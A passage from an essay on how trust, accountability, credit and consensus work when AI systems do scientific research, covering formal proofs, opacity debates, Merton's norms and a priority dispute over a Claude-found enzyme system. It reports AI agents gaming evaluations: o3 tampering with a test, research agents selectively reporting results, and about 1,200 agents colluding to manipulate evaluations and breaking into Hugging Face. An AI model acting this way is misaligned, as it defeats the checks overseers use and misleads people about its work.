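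De Millo and colleagues would hardly have expected mathematicians to believe a proof like this, yet James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence in it at 98 or 99%. Their account of how belief forms holds up better than their prediction, because people still examined, reused and argued over the definition, the library and the checkers, though not the proof. Using several checkers also helps in a way that using copies of one model does not, because different people wrote the checkers separately and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

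This is the best evidence so far for the remedy thesis. Readers can rely on the theorem without trusting Alpöge or Claude, so a single system can now give them grounds to believe its result. This works only because other people had already built the kernel and agreed on the definitions.

Formal recognition is slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In December IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era".

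### What people still have to judge

Somebody has to confirm that the definitions are the right ones. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was short and already in the library. For OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, a committee of five physicists had to do the checking. On 10 November they declared that the formal statement matched the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether the theory is mathematically sound. The second half, about the masses of its particles, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI had still not shared the 1,147-page written proof, and that the committee members "do not claim to fully understand" it. One of them was Arthur Jaffe, whose call for reliable written proofs had provoked Thurston.

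Machines may also be able to help with definitions. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each discrepancy in the Navier–Stokes proof, it explained the mismatch in a little over three minutes, but they had already told it where to look and what to suspect. They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can always do. That rules out a perfect translator, but it does not show that machines must do worse than people, who cannot solve every such case either.

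Lean also doesn't measure importance or novelty. Buzzard judged seven of the thirty papers relevant, but another expert might choose differently. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that the model had probably posed them itself. A kernel would accept a valid proof even if nobody had any reason to ask the question or somebody else had already answered it.

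Another question is whether anyone understands the result. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the one about a favourite problem of his. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, has drafted an exposition of the Riemann proof to help others learn its methods. A model might also write a good exposition, but only readers can report whether it helped them understand. If Thurston was right that mathematicians want understanding, much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis is still to come.

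### Sciences without a kernel

Proof checking works because mathematicians agree on the rules of inference and do not need to observe anything. It avoids the experimenter's regress because mathematicians can judge the rules in a proof checker's kernel without knowing whether the disputed theorem is true. Other sciences can use part of this method. Lean could check that a prediction follows from a physical theory, and the formal version would have to state every assumption. But Lean could not check whether an assumption about a detector, for example, is true.

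Even the Navier–Stokes result is about equations, which treat a fluid as continuous. A real fluid is made of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so a singularity marks a point where the equations stop describing it. Finding out how well they describe it before then requires measurement.

Jaffe and Quinn suspected that Thurston's account of a community sustaining knowledge fitted other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have much weaker tools for establishing reliability. Physicists' response to the Yang–Mills proof suggests that those tools can still be good enough. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments with extraordinary accuracy. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

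## Trust, reliance and answerability

A mathematician who checks a formal proof with Lean does not have to trust the author that each step is valid. Elsewhere in science, researchers constantly rely on one another's claims because they lack the time, equipment or training to check them.

### Reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks how people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence. He accepts relativity theory but cannot read the articles that support it, and his struggle with freshman calculus makes him doubt that he ever will. He still thinks his belief is rational. On his account, one person has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe it. In his case, the other person is a physicist who has done the work.

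B's reasons are unusual because they concern A's competence and not the claim itself. When Hardwig learned that physicists had evidence for relativity, the case for relativity did not get any stronger. B can ask another expert whether A is competent, but that only lengthens the chain of dependence. Hardwig argues that a sound chain must end with someone who has the evidence. In a large collaboration, where nobody has all of it, either only the group knows the result or its members know it without having most of the justification.

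A scientist whose results others depend on must be honest as well as competent, which is why many philosophers hold that science needs trust and not just reliance. Annette Baier argued that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. If a climber's rope snaps, she cannot blame the rope, but she can blame the partner who promised to inspect it and didn't.

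Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, traces the need for trust to teamwork, which is necessary because many projects take too long for one scientist or require several specialisms. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls the position that scientists must therefore trust one another the necessary trust view. A colleague could invent data, skip a tedious control or steal an idea. The colleague also makes choices that depend on values, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real effects. Collaborators who cannot follow the analysis have to trust that these choices were acceptable. Training, peer review and good documentation reduce the need for trust, but the people responsible for them need to be trustworthy too.

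By contrast, Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists can cooperate without trusting each other. He defines trusting a scientist as assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, and relying on her as assuming only that she can have good reasons and tries to. A baseball manager relies on his hitters in this sense. Even Ty Cobb, one of the best ever, got a hit in only about 37% of his attempts, so no manager should have assumed that he would get one. Machery also cites a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral fellow had made up his data. He says she need not give up research or go on trusting people, because she can rely on colleagues who show signs of competence and good intentions. This advice is sensible, but it would apply to a machine only if the machine could try to have good reasons.

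### Koskinen's argument

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that people do not know everything relevant to how they produce their results. A microscope may be opaque to the biologist who uses it, but its designers understand it and she could learn. Koskinen borrows the term "essential opacity" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys for processes that no human could fully follow, however much they studied. She thinks many systems based on machine learning are like this, even for their developers. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

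1. Researchers depend on work that they cannot check for themselves.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust somebody who can answer for the work.
3. Only those whom others can hold to account are fit to trust in this way, and AI systems are not among them.
4. Researchers may use an instrument they do not understand if they can trust someone who does understand it.
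5. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.
6. Scientists now depend on such systems to justify their claims.
7. The necessary trust view therefore cannot account for AI-based science, and no rival account both fits current practice and keeps what is right in that view.

Koskinen concludes that there is a gap in philosophy, not that the results are unreliable. She sees no difficulty when a system only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means.

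One of her examples shows why opacity matters. Researchers designed a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of colours. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. A scientist would notice if software called a seagull a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious error that looked plausible, and nobody could explain to her how the software had reached it.

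Koskinen considers treating a scientist and her AI system as a single extended knower, with the scientist answering for both. But the scientist cannot monitor the system's part of the work or explain it to colleagues. The alternative is to treat the system as what she calls a quasi-agent, which researchers depend on much as they would a colleague, although it cannot take responsibility. Neither option preserves the networks of trust that the view requires.

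### Two replies

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the premise that nobody can answer for an opaque system. He says that taking responsibility for something can mean either understanding everything that goes on inside it or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably and by accepted procedures. Developers can do the second. Peters thinks demanding full understanding asks too much, since parents answer for the damage a three-year-old does without knowing what happened in the child's brain. The same demand would prevent scientists from answering for their own conclusions, because they cannot fully observe their own thinking. He also worries that Koskinen's view gives developers an excuse to avoid responsibility.

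The example of the child is weaker than it looks, because a parent who pays for a broken window has answered for the damage but may be unable to vouch for the child's story about how it broke. Scientists need someone to vouch for a result. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in a rejoinder that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*. She wrote that developers may be morally and legally responsible for a tool but still unable to take informed epistemic responsibility for what it does. Taking that responsibility would require someone who can explain the criteria behind individual classifications.

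Peters answered with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. The neuroradiologist can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record. Explanation software can likewise highlight the features that influenced a classifier, and developers can test the highlights by masking those features and checking whether performance drops. Some uncertainty will remain, but Peters thinks that trust comes in degrees and that AI-based research may warrant somewhat less of it.

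He is right that nobody offers full transparency. But the plaques do more than show what influenced the radiologist, because other doctors know why plaques suggest Alzheimer's and can look at the scan and disagree. A highlighted patch gives them a reason only if they recognise something in it that bears on the diagnosis. When a classifier uses a pattern that nobody can interpret, scientists have to rely on its track record.

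Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system if empirical tests have established its reliability for the context in question, and if trustworthy researchers carried out those tests properly. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of DeepMind's protein program. Nobody can fully explain how it gets from a protein's sequence to its shape, but experimenters can determine the shape independently and compare it with the prediction. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers judged its predictions against structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published.

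Ortmann therefore still relies on trust, but in the people who evaluate the system, who have to understand the test and not the network. This seems to describe existing practice better. Doctors responsibly prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, similarly allows that scientific knowledge can be opaque to humans if it is properly integrated into collective science. Ortmann thinks that none of this poses a novel philosophical problem, while Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are novel.

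*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a comparison that shows why Ortmann's phrase about context matters. It checked predictions by AlphaFold3, the program's successor, against 74 experimental structures from one family of cell receptors. AlphaFold3 captured the overall shape of the receptors accurately but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. A chemist designing a drug to bind to such a receptor could not rely on AlphaFold3's record with overall shapes.

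### From a predictor to an agent

AlphaFold2 makes one kind of prediction, the structure of a protein, and experimenters had already determined many structures. An agent that writes papers makes many kinds of claims, and the interesting ones are new. Testers can measure how often it reproduces known results, but to rely on it for a new problem, they have to argue that the problem resembles the old ones. If the claim itself is in dispute, they face the experimenter's regress again.

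Unlike a structure predictor, an agent also chooses what to report, so it can run forty analyses and mention only the best. Mo describes an evaluation of two open-source systems that automate research from start to finish. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that such systems could choose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misuse metrics and select results after the fact. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished paper, and detecting them required the code and logs from the whole process.

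Some agents interfere with the test itself. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that when it asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, the model tampered with the evaluation software instead. When METR asked it afterwards whether this was what the user had intended, it answered no ten times out of ten. The model is old by now, but the episode shows why a good score is weaker evidence about an agent, which may tamper with the test, than about AlphaFold2.

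Unlike a classifier, an agent can give arguments for readers to check, which makes it easier to deal with in one respect. Mo mentions a collaboration on knot theory in which mathematicians used neural networks to find patterns, then proved theorems about those patterns. The networks' opacity did no harm, because the proofs could be checked without understanding the networks.

Readers have to take a report on somebody's word because no argument supports it, as when an agent writes that it ran a simulation twelve times and discarded none of the runs. They accept such reports from human authors largely because a lie could end a career. Ortmann's counterexample therefore extends to agents that do narrow, repeated tasks with known answers, but it does not establish when readers should believe an agent's account of its own work.

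### Substitutes for accountability

Mo gives three reasons why scientists accept explanations from colleagues whose minds are also opaque. Colleagues who give unreliable explanations lose their reputation, the community can exclude them for misconduct, and anyone can ask them follow-up questions. Reputation is a reward, but it also lets people judge a researcher's new claim by how earlier ones turned out. Exclusion deters carelessness and removes repeat offenders. Follow-up questions bring out what a paper omitted. A researcher who did the experiment can usually say why she dropped a sample, whereas one who made it up is likely to contradict himself eventually.

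Mo argues that agents lack all of this, and proposes recorded workflows as a substitute. Software would automatically save an agent's prompts, outputs and settings, and link each conclusion to the data that supported it. A reader who doubted the twelve simulations could look them up in the log, which is better for this purpose than a colleague's memory.

A log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Ordinary software can record which commands the agent ran and what they returned, and this record does not depend on the agent's honesty. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that current models can write a plausible explanation for an output that was already determined. They want agents to state what evidence they used and what would make their conclusion fail,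 so that others can try to refute it.

Somebody also has to read the logs. Mo imagines an agent that proposes 10,000 chemical compounds, 1% of which exploit quirks in the data and have no basis in biology. If a reviewer inspects 100 at random, her sample has only about a 64% chance of including even one of the 100 bad compounds, and she would still have to recognise it. Mo therefore suggests automatic checks on everything, human inspection of samples and flagged items, and full human review where the stakes are high. Mo argues that using AI to check AI only postpones the problem until a human has to judge. That is true, but the human might judge the checker's record on planted faults, which is far less work than reading every log.

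Even a complete log does not give critics anyone to complain to. Marchal and colleagues propose credentials for agents, cryptographically secure markers that could identify an agent's owner, model version and main training data. They acknowledge that such tracking could threaten privacy. Two cases described earlier show why it is useful to know who is responsible. OpenAI answered for its mathematical manuscripts, which no person had written, by withdrawing some and revising others. Economists had no one to question about the audit of Saez and Zucman because the auditor was anonymous.

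Credentials would also make track records more useful. Mo suggests lighter oversight for agents that people have verified extensively in one domain. But a track record applies only to a particular model with particular instructions and tools. Human scientists usually change gradually, while a company can suddenly change the model behind a service without telling its users.

Liability could partly replace sanctions as a deterrent. If an operator had to pay when its agent's published claim proved negligently wrong, the operator would have a reason to check claims before publication, and an insurer would want to see the agent's record before setting a premium. This might work where a false claim causes measurable damage, as when a faulty analysis leads a company to build the wrong product. The damage is harder to price when other laboratories waste years pursuing a mistake. Compensation also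 comes too late to help a reader decide whether to believe the claim.

### Who can sign a paper

Journals have so far kept responsibility with people. In 2023 *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same position that year. Agents4Science deliberately made an exception by allowing AI authors.

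Mo wants conferences and journals to go further and have authors declare which parts of the research AI contributed to, give the model version and settings, and name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. Mo's principle is that "AI may contribute, but humans remain accountable". Mo notes that, as of this year, no major journal requires authors to submit the records of what their agents did.

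In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) support the same division on philosophical grounds. They would reserve trust for people and their organisations and speak only of relying on AI, so that it stays clear who is responsible.

These rules establish who is to blame, but they cannot ensure that this person knows whether the work is sound. Because Lean had checked the proof, Levent Alpöge could put his name to it without fully understanding it. A biologist who signs for a week of an agent's unsupervised analysis has no such check. Unless she samples the logs or repeats part of the work, she accepts the risk of blame without having grounds to vouch for the analysis. This is a practical example of Koskinen's problem.

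### A machine with something to lose

Some of Mo's reasons for denying that agents can be accountable concern how developers build them now. An agent's memory usually ends with the session, and it has no career. But a developer could build an agent that works under one name for years, remembers its earlier papers, answers questions about them, and loses computing time when its claims fail. Other researchers could then consult its record and penalize it.

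On Machery's definition, they could perhaps rely on it as they would on a person, since he allows that people may try to have good reasons out of self-interest. Marchal and colleagues also judge by function. They say that if an agent reliably behaves honestly and admits what it does not know, it does the same job as an honest human, whatever its internal states.

Defenders of a more demanding notion of trust would object. The philosopher Karen Jones, whom Koskinen quotes, holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to act. An agent that avoided errors only to keep its computing time would respond to the penalty but not to the people who depended on it. Ronald Giere, another philosopher Koskinen discusses, tied agency to intention, responsibility and consciousness, and a longer memory provides none of these. Many human scientists also behave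 well partly to protect their careers, so defenders of this objection need to identify some further difference between them and the machine. The usual answer is that a person can understand why a colleague feels wronged. A publication record will not settle whether an AI system could understand this.

It would also be hard in practice to penalize an agent through its reputation. A human researcher who loses her reputation cannot start again as someone else without giving up her past work, but an operator can copy a disgraced agent's weights and run them under a new name. The penalty would have to follow the weights or fall on the operator, and if it fell on the operator, a person or company would be answering for the agent. Having something to lose would also give the agent a reason to hide its mistakes, as it does for people, so its colleagues would still want its logs, stored where the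 agent could not edit them.

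## Norms and credit as ways of organising research

A scientist's career depends on what her colleagues think of her work, so they have some influence over what she does, even though none of them is her boss. Robert Merton described two sources of that influence: the norms scientists expect one another to follow, and the recognition they give for new contributions.

### Four norms and the problems they solve

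Merton set out his norms in a 1942 essay. Each requires scientists to resist doing something that makes sense for an individual but harms the group.

A chemist who discovers a better catalyst could stay ahead of her rivals by keeping it secret, but then nobody else could build on it or find out if she was wrong. Under the norm of communism, her finding is common property. Busy readers may judge a paper by its author's fame or nationality to save time, and so miss good work by unknown people. Under the norm of universalism, they should judge every claim by the same impersonal criteria. Under the norm of organised scepticism, they should suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence.

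Disinterestedness is the easiest of the four norms to misread, because it sounds like a claim that scientists are selfless. Merton thought fraud was remarkably rare in science because expert colleagues scrutinise each other's work closely, not because scientists are unusually honest. Under that scrutiny, even selfish people are unlikely to benefit from cheating.

He also thought that scientists obey the norms because they believe them to be right as well as useful. Scientists learn the norms from example and sanctions, and eventually the norms become part of their conscience.

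Merton's norm of communism, under which scientists share their findings, would be a lot to ask if they got nothing in return, but on his account they get recognition. He wrote that a scientist's claim to "his" intellectual "property" "is limited to that of recognition and esteem". When a scientist gives away a catalyst she developed, for example, her colleagues attach her name to it.

The priority rule is the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, so a scientist who comes second may get very little. In 1957 Merton argued that scientists fight over priority because science as an institution prizes originality so highly, and not simply because they are vain. One famous fight was over calculus, which Isaac Newton worked out in the 1660s but did not publish. Gottfried Leibniz published his own version in 1684, and Newton's supporters accused him of plagiarism,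 partly because he had seen some of Newton's papers on a visit to London. Historians now generally think the two men developed calculus independently.

### How scientists break the norms

In 1974 the sociologist Ian Mitroff published a study of 42 leading scientists who had analysed the Apollo moon rocks. He interviewed them repeatedly over several years and concluded that each of Merton's norms had an opposite that scientists also followed.

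| Norm | Counter-norm | What a scientist following the counter-norm does |
|---|---|---|
| Communism | Secrecy | Protects new findings until she has secured priority |
| Universalism | Particularism | Judges work by its author's reputation and past output |
| Disinterestedness | Self-interestedness | Competes with colleagues for funding and recognition |
| Organised scepticism | Organised dogmatism | Invests her career in promoting her own theories |

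The moon scientists thought the idea of an emotionally detached researcher was naive. Some of the colleagues they considered most attached to their own theories were also among those they most admired. Mitroff argued that the counter-norms do some good, since a stubborn defender can keep a theory alive until it has been properly tested. But these 42 prominent scientists worked in one unusually competitive field and may not be typical.

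In 2007, Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries published a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Most endorsed the norms as ideals, but fewer said they lived up to them. On average, they thought other scientists' behaviour followed the counter-norms more than the norms, especially in competitive fields. People tend to judge themselves more kindly than their colleagues, so scientists' actual behaviour may fall somewhere between the two sets of answers.

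Merton's norms describe what scientists approve of more accurately than what they do. Credit helps explain the gap. A scientist has to publish to be recognised, so she eventually shares her results, but until then she has a reason to hide them from competitors.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that competition for credit can also make a community better at finding things out, by spreading researchers across different approaches.

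Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem, and each can use method A or method B. Exactly one method works. The probability is 0.8 that it is A and 0.2 that it is B. One researcher is enough to solve the problem with the working method, and everyone who chose that method shares one prize equally.

If all ten pick the method most likely to work, they all choose A, and the community fails one time in five. Suppose instead that they want the prize. With all ten on A, each expects 0.8 ÷ 10, or 0.08 of a prize. Someone who switches to B has only a 0.2 chance of winning but won't have to share, so she expects 0.2 of a prize and is better off.

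| Researchers on A and B | Expected prize for each on A | Expected prize for each on B | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.080 | none there yet | 80% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 100% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.114 | 0.067 | 100% |

When nine researchers work on A and one works on B, one of the nine gains by moving to B, because half of B's prize is worth 0.1 and her share on A is worth only 0.089. Once eight work on A and two on B, nobody gains by moving, because each researcher expects 0.1, while a third on B would expect 0.067 and a ninth on A would expect 0.089. Competition therefore leads to eight researchers on A and two on B, and the community always succeeds, although none of the ten was trying to help it.

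In this example the second researcher on B is wasted, since one would have been enough. Kitcher's own model is more realistic because a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. If each researcher on the right method has a 50% chance of getting it to work, the best split is six on A and four on B, which gives a 97.5% chance of success. Competition leads to nine on A and one on B, which gives about a 90% chance. That is better than the 80% from putting everyone on A, but well below the best split.

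Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the first discoverer should get all the credit, a convention known as the priority rule, because society gains very little when somebody discovers the same thing again. If two methods might both work and runners-up also received full credit, researchers using the weaker method could expect a reward even when the stronger one had already solved the problem, so too many would choose the weaker method. The priority rule corrects for this by rewarding only the discovery that society can use.

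### What competition for credit costs

Strevens's justification assumes that the first result is right. If it has a good chance of being wrong, a second team that repeats the work gives society something valuable, but the priority rule still treats that team as a runner-up. This is one reason scientists attempt so few replications.

Credit also encourages haste. Suppose that a scientist can do either one careful study a year, with a 90% chance of being right, or two quick ones, each with a 60% chance. If journals cannot tell the difference, the quick studies bring her twice the credit, but they produce an average of 0.8 false results a year, compared with 0.1 from the careful study. In 2018, Remco Heesen used a more general model to argue that the reward structure of science pushes scientists to favour speed and impact over reproducibility. He doubted that the proposed reforms would fully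 solve the problem.

The most obvious danger of seeking credit is fraud, since a scientist who wants credit badly enough may invent a result. But Liam Kofi Bright (2017) showed that fraud could get worse if scientists cared only about the truth. A researcher who is sure that a drug works, but whose trial comes out badly, may falsify the data because she wants other people to believe what she takes to be true. Kevin Zollman (2018) compared scientists who wanted only truth, only credit, or both. Those who wanted both did best in many of the situations he modelled, but not all.

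### Dividing the work by command

The ten researchers need a prize because nobody can tell them what to do. An owner who runs ten AI agents can assign two of them to method B. In the harder version of the example, she could assign four and get the 97.5% that competition failed to reach. The head of a human laboratory also divides work this way, but her staff may resent being sent to the method that will probably fail, whereas an agent with no stake in winning gives up nothing by working on it.

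Instead of giving separate orders, the owner can have each agent independently choose B with probability 0.2. There is then about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that no agent chooses B. In the simple version of the example, the community succeeds about 98% of the time. This is slightly worse than competition, but a random number generator is much easier to set up than a system of rewards.

One advantage of credit over both of these is that it does not depend on one person's estimates. An owner who wrongly believes that B cannot work will assign nobody to it. Under competition, a single researcher who disagrees can try B on her own and keep the whole prize if she is right. An owner could let her agents form their own estimates, but copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake about B. Command looks sufficient when somebody can estimate the odds reasonably well, but competition is more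 useful when the main need is to find the person who sees what everyone else has missed.

Merton's other problems also change when all the agents have one owner. The agents have no rivals to hide results from, so the owner can have software save everything in a common store. To enforce universalism, she can remove the authors' names from papers before other agents review them. But she should keep a record of which model wrote each paper and each review, because a model's approval of work by another copy of itself is weak evidence that the work is sound. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends recording this information for the same reason. Human scientists should likewise ignore who is speaking when they judge an argument, but they need to know who is speaking to count how many independent people accept it.

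### Copies, new names and several owners

Research can't be organised by command when the agents belong to different companies, because no company can assign another's agents to a particular project. The companies need something to compete for, and they have the same motive as human scientists to keep findings secret until they can claim them.

Copying then makes it possible to cheat. If one of the eight researchers on A is an agent and its owner adds eight copies of it, there are sixteen researchers on A and she owns nine of them. She now collects nine sixteenths of the prize if A works, up from one eighth, although her copies have not made success any more likely. The expected share of each of the other seven falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so some of them would do better on B, and the division of labour comes to depend on how many copies an owner can afford.

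The obvious fix is to reward each owner once, however many agents she runs. Törnberg, who runs an experimental journal for research agents, holds operators accountable because agents can be copied, replaced or renamed. He would let operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others, but warns that they might write superficial reviews or collude. A company could still be rewarded more than once by registering several subsidiaries, but that is slower and easier to detect than renaming an agent.

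Retraining can change how an agent is disposed to act. A human scientist takes years to absorb the norms of her field and cannot easily drop them when they put her at a disadvantage. A developer could train a whole population of agents to share data and report failed experiments, and might get better compliance than Anderson and her colleagues found among people. But the next round of training could remove those habits just as quickly if the company decided that secrecy was more profitable, so outsiders would have to test each new version for them.

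### Approval in place of credit

Current AI agents do not work for prizes, but training on answers that people prefer can leave a model with a general tendency to seek approval. This tendency resembles a scientist's desire for credit, though it differs in one way that matters a great deal for the division of labour.

In Kitcher's model, researchers who use the same method compete for a fixed prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more of them choose it. A rater's approval of AI agents normally isn't divided this way. If a rater rewards each of ten agents for choosing the more promising of two methods, all ten can choose it and get full marks, and none has an incentive to try the other. A developer could restore the effect by splitting one reward among all the agents that succeed with the same method.

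The drawbacks of credit carry over more easily. An agent that has learned to seek good scores has a reason to make its work look better than it is, as o3 did when it tampered with METR's test. Törnberg describes a more alarming case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised way to communicate. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system. Their training may not have been the only cause, but agents that aimed only to finish their assigned tasks would have had less reason to investigate how they were being scored.

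Scientific credit also tends to come from experts, who can withdraw it years later if a result fails. The reward in training usually comes straight after the answer, from a rater or program that may never receive evidence of whether the answer was right. Developers could wait until other laboratories had tried to replicate a result before rewarding it, but that would make training extremely slow. If Bright is right, making agents care only about truth wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent certain of its conclusion might also misreport a few measurements that didn't fit it.

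### The dispute over the jumbo phage enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a biological discovery. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), credits the discovery to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes.

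Anthropic's agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples to start from. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. In jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside an enzyme gene and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

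Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and they appear in a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor. His group, which called them "jumbotrons", had not published its findings, but it had shared a great deal with Claude, including drafts of Mestre's dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

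The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic accepted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. Mestre says that his group knew about the repeats more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, at least partly supports him. Shipman told the reporter that he had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years, and that "many of us know about these systems".

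Mestre therefore has a good claim to have made the discovery first, and Anthropic to have published the wider system first. Newton and Leibniz were in much the same position. Scientists usually favour whoever publishes first, because an unpublished finding is of no use to anyone else. By that standard, Mestre's group waited too long. But scientists who apply it assume that the second discoverer worked independently, and Mestre doubted that Claude had.

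He was suspicious because the agents quickly found jumbotrons, which are rare and have RNA genes that are hard to tell from random sequences, and because they used the same 2022 experiment on infected microbes that his group had analysed. Anyone checking whether the phages make this RNA would have had a reason to consult such data, which weakens the second point as evidence. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work.

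Mestre later told CNN that he could not show that anyone had taken it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He now thought it more plausible that people had contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggested.

The dispute then becomes one about how to divide credit within Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's documents. The announcement says the scientists' involvement was limited to the first prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report describes a search "without human intervention", followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Ilya Finkelstein,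 a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. On this evidence, Claude noticed the pattern, but experts chose where it should look and helped interpret what it found.

There is also less to take credit for than the announcement might suggest. Nobody knows what ART does, and the report has not gone through journal peer review and states that it does not show the enzyme to be active.

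Claude had nothing to gain from winning the argument, but Anthropic did, because it is expected to go public and has made biology central to its mission. An agent's owner received the credit for its work and was therefore the one tempted to claim too much. Anthropic was also Mestre's supplier, which created a risk similar to the one a scientist takes when she sends a manuscript to a journal and a referee could steal her idea. But referees do not usually run laboratories that can search a database with 950 agents in a day.

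Mestre has started moving his projects away from Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. Others may publish sooner, before someone else's agents find the same thing. Earlier publication would be good for communism in Merton's sense, but it would also reward the haste that worried Heesen.

Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by releasing the exact prompts and the agents' logs. It could also let outsiders repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also found the repeats, Claude would not have needed his work to find them. If it failed, the reason might be that it had not seen his drafts, or that the older model was worse at biology.

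## When agreement is evidence of truth

Mario Rodríguez Mestre's group and Anthropic's agents both reported DNA repeats beside the jumbo phage enzymes. A second report usually makes the first more credible, but Claude's would add much less if Claude had got the idea from Mestre's drafts, just as a newspaper adds little to a story it copied from another. A scientific consensus can have the same problem on a larger scale, since thousands of people may accept a claim that only a few of them have examined.

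### Knowledge or a sign of knowledge

Helen Longino makes consensus part of what scientific knowledge is. On her account, a community knows something when its agreement has survived criticism under her four conditions and also fits the world. To apply this, an outsider has to find out how the community argues. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reports that Alvin Goldman doubted the conditions pick out the right communities. A loose reading could admit creationists who have their own peer-reviewed journals, and a strict one could exclude biologists who ignore creationists.

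Other philosophers hold that consensus is evidence of knowledge but, like any other evidence, can mislead. Goldman argued that another person's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Disciples who believe whatever their guru tells them would agree either way, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many of them there are.

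Aviezer Tucker applied a similar idea to whole groups. He thinks shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members have nothing else in common, such as an ideology or a financial interest, that would explain why they agree. Soviet biologists' agreement on Trofim Lysenko's theory of inheritance fails the first condition, because those who rejected the theory risked being sent to the Gulag.

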